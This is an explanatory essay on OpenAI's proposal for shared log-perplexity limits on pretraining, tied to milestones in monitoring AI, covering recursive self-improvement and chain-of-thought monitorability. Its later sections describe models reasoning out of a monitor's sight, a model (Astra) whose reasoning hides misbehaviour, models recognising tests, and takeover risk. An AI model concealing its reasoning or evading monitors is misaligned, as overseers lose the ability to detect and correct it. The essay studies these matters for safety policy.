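The idea predates OpenAI's proposal. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote a speaker in an OpenAI discussion about building GPT-4.5, who said that lower test loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

字母榜's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) uses an example from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist before Pachocki, to explain why guessing the next word might take intelligence. To guess the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel, you have to have understood the book. The article also compares pretraining to the work of Kepler, who reduced more than twenty years of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A model is trained on far too much text to memorise it word for word, so it has to find rules that cover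 many cases.

The detective novel also illustrates a weakness of the measure, which is that the size of a fall in log-perplexity reveals little about what a model has learned. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens, and a better model gives the murderer's name a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.2. The value of −ln p for that token falls by 1.5, but the log-perplexity of the whole novel falls by only 0.000015. If a model instead learns how one company names its variables, and this lowers −ln p by 0.5 on 3% of the tokens in the company's code, log-perplexity on that code falls by 0.015, a thousand times as much.

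### The capabilities at each level

As evidence, Pachocki describes what OpenAI's models could do at each stage. The values below come from overfeed.news and 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate the first model on OpenAI's chart.

| Model | Log-perplexity | New capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | not on the chart | coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 (2020) | not on the chart | learning from examples in the prompt |
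| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful chains of thought |
| GPT-6 generation | below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| GPT-6 generation | about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | unknown |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but the model gained capabilities that nobody had trained for directly. For example, if a prompt contained three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would often translate the fourth.

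The mathematics is the most impressive part of the list. 字母榜 reports that OpenAI had been trying its models on open problems for over a year when it switched to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and the results became "groundbreaking". Researchers watched on Slack as the model solved one problem after another that they had been thinking about for years. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that these results did not come from special training on the problems, which is why Pachocki credits the better base model.

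On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. One of them proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that every "non-trivial" zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proved that the real part is never more than 7/8. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman called the proof the most important achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

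The boundaries in the table are less clear than they look. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning could help a lot. This raised the score of an OpenAI model of GPT-3's size from about 16% to 47% on a set of school maths problems. GPT-4 made chains of thought much more useful, but someone else could reasonably have put that capability one row higher.

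The table also has no entries between 0.91 and 0.8. OpenAI's models stayed in the upper part of that range for almost three years while they learned to reason at length and to carry out long programming tasks as agents. If new capabilities come mainly from better compression, the models' progress during those years needs an explanation.

### Whether later training only draws out what is there

If reinforcement learning mostly harnesses what pretraining produced, as Pachocki believes, then GPT-4's base model could already reason step by step, and o1's developers found a way to make it do so reliably.

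But anyone can describe any gain from post-training this way after the fact. To test the claim, a researcher can give a base model the same problem hundreds of times and check whether it ever finds the answer. Yang Yue and colleagues did this with open-weight models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly reduced the number of attempts the models needed to find answers that the base models could already find.

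This supports Pachocki, at least for small models and the modest amounts of reinforcement learning in that study. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over. Even if the ability was "already there", a base model that finds a working cyberattack once in five hundred attempts is much less dangerous than a finished model that finds it on the first. People who want to limit dangerous capabilities have to consider that difference.

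### The correlation between loss and ability

There is strong evidence that perplexity correlates with ability, but it could do so without causing it. Neither a correlation nor a causal link would guarantee that anyone could forecast a particular ability from perplexity.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the same mixture of data, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). They tested the models at many points during training and found that models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on the benchmarks, even when one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was larger and trained on less. On some benchmarks, including a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models did no better than guessing until their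 loss fell to about 2.2.

That is close to what Pachocki describes, with a capability appearing once loss falls below a certain value. (The 2.2 comes from different text and a different tokenizer, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures.) But Du and colleagues used the same data, tokenizer and basic design for all their models, while OpenAI has had four years to change all of these.

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models from different organisations in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). To allow for differences in tokenizers, they measured how many bits each model needed per character of text, then compared this with its average benchmark scores in three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with a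 correlation of about −0.95 (−1 would be a perfect line).

Huang's team matched the text to the ability, using code for programming and mathematical papers for mathematics. By analogy, OpenAI's loss on its own code should indicate its models' programming ability better than their ability in, say, biology.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho later reanalysed earlier results and found that scores on only 39% of the tasks followed a simple trend as loss fell. Scores on the others jumped, stayed flat, got worse or moved erratically. An average over many benchmarks can follow loss closely even when scores on many individual tasks do not, and only a few tasks may matter for a safety limit.

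In current models, lower perplexity correlates most clearly with what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that finished models do better at such work when their base models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models, measuring ability by the length of task they can complete without a chain of thought. This makes sense because a base model has to predict each token without first writing out any reasoning, so perplexity measures something close to unaided thinking.

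In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan cites models' scores on the company's index, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Of two models that don't write out their reasoning at length, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and a higher score, 137 against 127. The reasoning model o1 breaks this pattern with a score of 142.5. Pachocki acknowledges that chains of thought make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

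A correlation across several years of models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, better data and more careful post-training, and they are better at most things. Almost anything that has grown steadily since 2020, including the cost of a training run, would correlate with ability across these models. Du's experiment is more convincing than OpenAI's history in this respect because Du's team trained its models for the comparison and kept most other things fixed.

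### Whether better prediction causes ability

A perplexity limit would change how developers train their models, so it matters whether lower perplexity makes models more capable or is only a sign that they are. If developers can make models more capable without lowering perplexity, the limit won't stop them.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu and colleagues showed that this can happen even without changing the post-training. On simplified datasets, models that had reached the lowest possible loss still differed in how well they did on other tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. The researchers could improve those results by continuing pretraining after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or choosing a different training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, the better ones tended to be in "flatter" regions,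 where small changes to their parameters changed the loss less.

These models were small and trained on artificial data, and frontier models are probably not at the floor yet. The finding could matter more as they approach it, because loss would then stop distinguishing between models while their abilities could keep improving.

A model can also predict well without the kind of understanding that the comparison with Kepler suggests. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict well where planets would go next. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best described its answers was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed depending on which planetary systems they looked at. The model had found shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits. A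 frontier model learns from much more varied text, where narrow shortcuts should fail more often, but nobody can tell from its average loss which parts of its knowledge are shortcuts.

Veličković and colleagues prove that a model that confidently copies one long string must fail on another with nearly the same log-perplexity. As the model's loss on the first string approaches zero, the training signal from the second disappears too, so more pretraining of the same kind would not fix the error. Their paper also cites studies of long documents, in which models had low perplexity but couldn't find information in the middle of the text. Such a model could have lower perplexity than another model and still fail at a task the other can do.

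The steps that developers usually take to lower loss, such as training larger models on more and better data, also make models more capable, and Du's results suggest that loss summarises the effect of size and data well. But developers can also lower loss in ways that add little ability, for example by training on code that resembles the test set. They can also change a model's design. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its calculations through the same layers several times, and argues that such designs can further improve what models do without written reasoning.

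The mathematical results are the best evidence that lower perplexity makes frontier models more intelligent. OpenAI had been working on open problems with earlier models and saw a sudden change when it used a model with a better base. It hasn't shown that the base was the only important difference, since a new model normally gets new post-training too. A proper experiment would apply the same post-training to base models at 0.90 and 0.76 and give both the same problems and computing time. If only the 0.76 model solved them, Pachocki's explanation would be hard to dispute.

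### Forecasting particular capabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Mowshowitz quotes the remark directly below the data.

Yudkowsky is right about the list, because Pachocki matched the capabilities to the values after seeing both. OpenAI could have used small models to forecast that a larger one would reach 0.76, but nobody said beforehand that a model would start solving open problems in mathematics at that value. Du's threshold of 2.2 has the same limitation, since the researchers found it by training models past it.

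Developers can sometimes forecast narrower abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted fairly accurately the model's success rate on a set of short programming problems by extrapolating from much smaller models. This worked because the smaller models could already solve some of the problems. When small models score zero on a task, developers have no trend to extrapolate. Small models often score zero on the abilities that worry safety researchers most, such as running a large cyberattack without help.

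Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at the next stage, as models enter the window from 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and according to 字母榜, he suggested that researchers may not be testing for them today.

I find this believable, given how often new models have surprised their developers, but it is a weak prediction. Almost any impressive new ability in a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it, and people find new uses for every generation of models. It would fail only if such a model were barely more capable than one at 0.76. Pachocki could strengthen it by naming a few tests that no current model passes and estimating how likely a model in the window is to pass them.

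It is also unclear how big a step the window represents. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would be another 0.08. In ordinary perplexity, though, the first step goes from 2.69 to 2.48 and the second from 2.14 to 1.97, so the second is about a fifth smaller. There is no more reason to measure intelligence on one scale than on the other.

The choice makes a much larger difference if intelligence depends on the distance to the entropy floor. 杨 reports that Pachocki thinks small improvements near the floor could bring large jumps in intelligence, but that nobody knows where the floor is. If it is 0.60 for OpenAI's test code, a model going from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the remaining gap. If it is 0.30, the same improvement would close only 15%.

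METR's finding that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 therefore doesn't mean that intelligence has grown seven times faster. A limit could work without a unit of intelligence, because developers only need to know that models below the line are more dangerous than models above it. To decide where to draw the line, though, they need at least a rough idea of what models below it could do, and they don't have one for 0.68 to 0.70.

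There may be little time to find out whether lower perplexity means greater intelligence. If log-perplexity keeps falling from GPT-6.2 Astra's level by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, OpenAI would release a model at 0.70, the top of the window, around April 2027 and one at 0.68 by the end of May. Its unreleased model, at 0.732, is already almost halfway from Astra to 0.70.

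## The warning that AI research could speed up training from 2027

That projection assumes that pretraining keeps improving at its 2026 rate, and Pachocki thinks the rate could rise. After describing how OpenAI's models began solving one open mathematical problem after another, he wrote that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. Reuters reports that progress could then outpace monitoring and other safety work.

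Pachocki gives no probability in the essay, and 2027 is the earliest date he considers possible. Some coverage is bolder, such as 杨's 8 December article about an interview with Pachocki. It says he thinks the breakthroughs in mathematics will very likely be repeated in deep learning within months, but elsewhere it says this might happen from 2027. The essay's version is safer to rely on.

### How the loop would work

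The warning describes a form of recursive self-improvement that needs no new hardware:

1. AI agents do research on training. They suggest changes to the method or the data, write the code, test the changes on small models and analyse the results.
2. Some of the changes make training more efficient, so the same compute buys a lower perplexity.
3. The company uses these changes to train its next base model.
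4. After post-training, the new model is a better research agent than the last one, and it goes back to step 1.

People have been doing steps 1 to 3 for years, with large effects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, measured those effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' benchmark scores. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall. Under the scaling law that Liu gives, 44 times the compute shrinks the gap between a model's loss and the floor by about 44%. In an avalanche, AI agents might find gains of that size in months.

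Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much more productive each improvement makes the AI researchers and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In the table below, which uses made-up numbers, the first doubling of training efficiency takes six months, and each doubling makes the AI researchers 1.5 times as productive.

| Doubling | Months, if each needs 1.2 times as much work as the last | Months, if each needs 1.8 times as much |
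|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 3rd | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 4th | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 2.5 | 12.4 |

Automating research is not enough to make progress accelerate. AI does all the research in both columns, but progress accelerates only in the first.

### How much research the agents do now

OpenAI has published two reports on this. The later one, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out four days before Pachocki's essay. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%, as 虎嗅网 notes in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

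Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

If the odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks kept growing at the same pace, the success rate would reach 90% around February 2028, close to OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a researcher's job includes much more than tasks of a few hours.

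The target appears in OpenAI's earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. In it, the company said it had already built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents failed at more than half of much shorter tasks in October, but that figure counts only work done without help, whereas the intern can ask for help. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

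The success rates also don't show how much of AI research the agents can do, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have chosen harder ones as the agents improve. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. METR has trouble measuring AI research abilities too, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

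In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and by the November report this had risen to $2,400. In August, agents were already working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked.

The most important question for an avalanche in pretraining is whether agents contribute ideas. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested changes. Pachocki describes similar help in the interview that 杨 covers, saying that models suggest approaches researchers hadn't considered and help them turn vague ideas into workable plans.

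According to the September report, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

There is also evidence from Anthropic, where METR staff spent three months and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration, but 虎嗅网 adds that the evidence could not rule out other explanations.

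OpenAI's falling loss is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. METR's fitted trend turns sharply downwards in February 2026, and the models released around then had finished pretraining before that. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly, and agents did not work more hours than people until June. Something else, such as human research or bigger training runs, must have started the fall, although agents may have helped sustain it.

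### Whether pretraining will follow mathematics

Patel makes the most detailed case that AI research will speed up training. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI's success in mathematics did much to change his mind.

Patel's argument depends on a difference between what mathematicians and AI companies want from research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them little may disappoint them even if it settles a famous conjecture. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI research needs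 these abilities less than mathematics does.

Patel also thinks that people have yet to combine many useful ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known. Persistent agents that know the whole literature should be good at finding such combinations.

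Cindy Wu argued in a reply to Patel on X that he had skipped the hardest part of AI research, finding measures of progress that a model can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that pretraining already has such a measure, the loss on held-out text. An agent can change the training method, train a small model, and see at once whether the loss has gone down.

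If Patel is right, the quantity Pachocki wants to limit is also the one AI researchers would find easiest to improve. Alignment has no comparable measure. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have recognised the tests, and an agent can't tell which from a score. This is a good reason to expect automated research to speed up pretraining more than safety work, even though OpenAI hopes to use its automated researcher for both.

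One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a training method requires training a model. A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one. Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25, about two million times as much. No company can run thousands of experiments at that scale, however many ideas its agents produce.

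### What could slow it down

In its September report, OpenAI expects bottlenecks of this sort. As agents take over more work, the tasks they do worst will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Compute also limits progress, and may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

Suppose agents do 60% of the work on a project ten times as fast as people, and the remaining 40%, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The project would take 46% of the original time, making it only 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise that above 2.5 times. To get a much larger speed-up, the company would have to shrink the 40%, for example by having agents choose better experiments so that it needs fewer of them.

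Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks models are already intelligent enough to automate all AI research, because the field requires much less raw intelligence than proving the Riemann hypothesis. But according to 虎嗅网's account of his post, he also thinks that, in general, models still lack know-how in particular fields, engineering pipelines and experiments. Those could take a long time to supply.

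Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will take off soon. In November he discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI systems use a fixed amount of compute and data more and more efficiently, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

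Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. Speaking for himself in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

The published evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. It shows that agents speed up a lot of research work, but not how quickly new training methods are getting harder to find, and that rate determines which column of the table above applies. Even Erdil's estimate of a 10% chance of ten years' progress in six months would be reason enough to agree on a limit beforehand.

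### Why the warning matters to the proposal

Pachocki's limit applies to the result of training. If developers agree not to train a model below a log-perplexity of, say, 0.70, the agreement holds however little compute they need to get there, and whether a human or an agent found the method. Under a cap on compute, developers could train more capable models each time training became more efficient. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, was unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone. Tenobrus's reason was that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

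The warning also affects when developers should agree on limits. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would need about eleven weeks to get from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70. At three times that rate, it would need less than four weeks, leaving rival companies very little time to negotiate.

Under a perplexity limit, however, agents could keep using small models to find better training methods while developers waited at the limit. If the agents made training ten times as efficient before the limit was lifted, the first large model afterward could close about 30% of the remaining gap to the floor in one step, under the scaling law used earlier. Christiano goes further than Pachocki and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, since a rival who stole them could continue even if the original developer stopped.

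## How the shared limits would work and why they are tied to monitoring

Pachocki proposes the limits in a single paragraph of his essay. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes that paragraph in full. Pachocki asks for an industry standard that pairs a limit with a milestone. The limit is a value of some measure that every developer can track, "based on perplexity and other measurements". The milestone is a concrete advance in people's ability to understand and monitor AI. His only example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs (usually AI models themselves) that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once researchers had reached the milestone, developers could cross the limit and would agree on the next limit and milestone, and so on.

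Pachocki's limit would have no set end date and would last until the milestone was reached. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months.

The proposal also differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing safety policies, which mostly name dangers in advance, such as help with making biological weapons, and require safeguards once tests show that a model poses them. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window to have capabilities that perhaps nobody is testing for today, so he wants a trigger that works without a list of dangers.

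A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A shared limit would spread that burden across companies, but it would hold back the leader first, and companies further behind could keep improving their base models until they caught up.

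### Shared norms for evaluating new models

Pachocki also makes a request that does not depend on any limit. He wants frontier developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to "red-team" their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. Red-teaming a safety case means looking for flaws in it as an opponent would. The agreed norms would include transparency standards, which set out what developers have to publish or show each other.

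Stanciuc takes this to mean that laboratories would check each other's safety claims. Pachocki's wording would also allow outside critics.

The deadline is tight because developers often use a new model internally well before they sell it. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI could have a model inside the window by early February 2027. But the norms should be easier to agree on than a limit, since no company would have to give up a training run for them. Altman suggested in his post on X, which Mowshowitz quotes, that discussing perplexity could help companies develop the safety standards they promised in the White House accord.

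### What Pachocki left open

Pachocki names neither a value nor a starting date for the first limit, though the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is the obvious place for it. OpenAI's unreleased model has already passed any limit above 0.732 on the company's test. Training can also continue while developers negotiate. Davidmanheim would rather begin by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules, because the risk is high and its size is unknown.

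He does not name the "other measurements" either. Anthropic has suggestions. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the company wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers would then have to decide how to combine them, and the choice can matter as much as the values. Suppose they had agreed in early 2025 on a log-perplexity of 0.89 and a score of 145 on Anthropic's capability index:

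| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score | Over the limit if either measure counts | Over the limit only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | yes | no |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | yes | no |

With the stricter rule OpenAI could not have trained either model, and with the looser one it could have trained both.

It is also unclear what counts as crossing a limit. It could mean finishing a base model, letting the developer's own staff use it, or selling it. Pachocki refers to a limit "on development", which suggests he means training. A limit on sales alone would do little about his main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

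It is also unclear whose monitoring has to improve. Pachocki writes of "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean the ability of the whole field. Kaplan seems to think he means that each laboratory would adopt the limits individually and wait until its own monitoring is good enough. If one success lifts the limit for everyone, a company could cross it without having a working monitor, unless the inventor has to share it. If every company has to reach the milestone separately, the first to do so gets a head start. That would reward research on monitoring, but it would also give companies a reason to keep their best methods secret.

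Someone has to decide when the milestone has been met, but the Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor the one by Altman and Brockman provides for outside checks. If developers judge the milestone themselves, companies waiting at the limit will all benefit from a lenient judgment, including those meant to check their rivals. Pachocki wanted outside enforcement in September, so he may just not have addressed this yet.

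The essay includes no penalty for a developer that breaks the promise, and no rule on whether the others would still have to keep theirs. A public commitment might still have some legal weight. A state could argue that a developer misled the public by breaking its promise to stop, much as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

Pachocki does not say whether the limit would restrict post-training. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety commitments for years, asked under Davidmanheim's post whether OpenAI meant to allow all of it. If the limit used only perplexity, it would have to allow all post-training.

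Davidmanheim's own complaint was that the limits would be unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied on X that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would not be hard. Davidmanheim was not satisfied, and thought a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

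The clarification fits what Pachocki wrote, since he asks for a standard but does not offer one. It also answers the complaint reasonably well, because nobody has yet written a rule that could be unfair. But it leaves Anthropic, Google and the others with nothing to accept or refuse. OpenAI could have named a value for its own models and invited its rivals to match it, which would have given them a specific number to debate.

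### A hypothetical limit from agreement to release

All the events and numbers in the following example are made up, and it fills the gaps with one possible set of answers.

In January 2027 five developers agree on a first limit equivalent to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. The limit covers training, so none of them may finish a base model that scores below it. The milestone is a monitor that does not rely on the chain of thought and catches at least 95% of the misbehaviour in a secret set of test cases, with false alarms on no more than 0.1% of harmless cases. Evaluators from outside the five companies run the test.

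In February one of the companies plans a large training run. It uses small models to forecast a log-perplexity of 0.69, which is below the limit, so it has to shrink the run. It aims for 0.71 to leave a margin, because loss often drops a little faster near the end of a run, when the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments. If the floor for the test code is 0.40 and the scaling law Liu gives holds, reaching 0.71 takes about a third less compute than reaching 0.69. The company finishes the base model in April and releases the product in June. It has been able to sell something new under the limit, but its next base model can hardly be better than this one.

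In July a rival submits a monitor that examines the numbers inside a model while it works. The monitor catches 384 of 400 planted cases, or 96%, with few false alarms. With so few cases, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true rate could be 94%, and the evaluators refuse to approve the monitor. In September the rival tries again with 2,000 cases. The monitor catches 1,920, again 96%, but the margin is now less than one point, so the evaluators declare the milestone met.

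The rival shares its monitor with the others, as the agreement requires, and the five companies settle on a second limit of 0.65 with a harder milestone. In October the first company starts a run that it expects to end at 0.66, and the run finishes in December. Before the company's staff may use the model, two of the other companies and an outside team spend three weeks looking for flaws in its safety case. They notice that the evaluators tested the monitor only on models above 0.70, and ask the company to repeat the test on the new model. This time the monitor catches 91%. The company improves the monitor, repeats the test and releases the model in March 2028.

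### Why the limits depend on monitoring

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases. OpenAI cannot show that its models will always be aligned, so it argues that it would notice if they weren't. This argument no longer works if a new model is harder to monitor than the last. This is why Pachocki ties progress in pretraining to progress in monitoring rather than to, say, better security or new laws.

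So far the argument has relied mainly on the chain of thought. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had already described this kind of monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions in building a model affect the ability to read its reasoning.

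The proposal bases the limits on perplexity because a base model that predicts better can usually do more thinking "in its head". A person can multiply 7 by 8 mentally but needs paper for 4,738 times 926, so someone who reads the paper afterwards can follow only the long multiplication. As models improve, they can do more of their work without writing out steps that a monitor could read.

OpenAI published its study, which Pachocki co-wrote, twelve days before his essay. The researchers measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one. They used these as stand-ins for monitorability, which they did not measure itself across all the stages of training. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to model design increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by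 other models could increase models' control over what they write in their chains of thought. The researchers call both stand-ins imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pachocki links to the study in the paragraph that proposes the limits.

draganover put a number on the part that involves perplexity on 5 December. The estimate is that an internal OpenAI model can complete tasks that take a person about 25 minutes without any visible reasoning, with a range from 15 to 50 minutes. That is how the figures appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary that an AI model wrote, and they deserve some caution for that reason too. If the trend holds, models will manage hour-long tasks by 2027. Given the range, that would mean an improvement of anywhere between 1.2 and 4 times.

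Twenty-five minutes is enough for a lot of ordinary office work, but most large projects take much longer. A model still has to write things down to complete those projects, and overseers can read what it writes.

The relationship extends beyond OpenAI's models, since draganover also found it among 25 open-weight ones. Claude models were harder to test because outsiders cannot always turn off the models' reasoning. draganover left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions. If a remaining model reasoned before answering, draganover marked that answer wrong, so the Claude scores may be too low.

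GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did much better without visible reasoning than their perplexity would suggest. GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend of earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. draganover attributes this to Astra's reported looped design. So developers would probably have to stop lowering perplexity to stop the growth of unwritten reasoning, but that would not be enough.

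This is a problem for a limit that relies on perplexity alone. If developers want to stop while they can still follow what their models are doing, they should also measure how long a task a model can complete without a chain of thought. OpenAI already measures this, and it would be a better choice for one of the "other measurements" than another general score of ability.

There is more direct evidence that monitorability has declined, though it does not isolate perplexity as the cause. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report that comes with a model, Astra scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard tests of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra had a better base model and reportedly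 a new design, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the decline.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers before release. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This finding is the most useful confirmation of what OpenAI reports about itself, because AISI has no product to sell and no proposal of its own to defend here.

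#### Reasons to think monitoring could keep up

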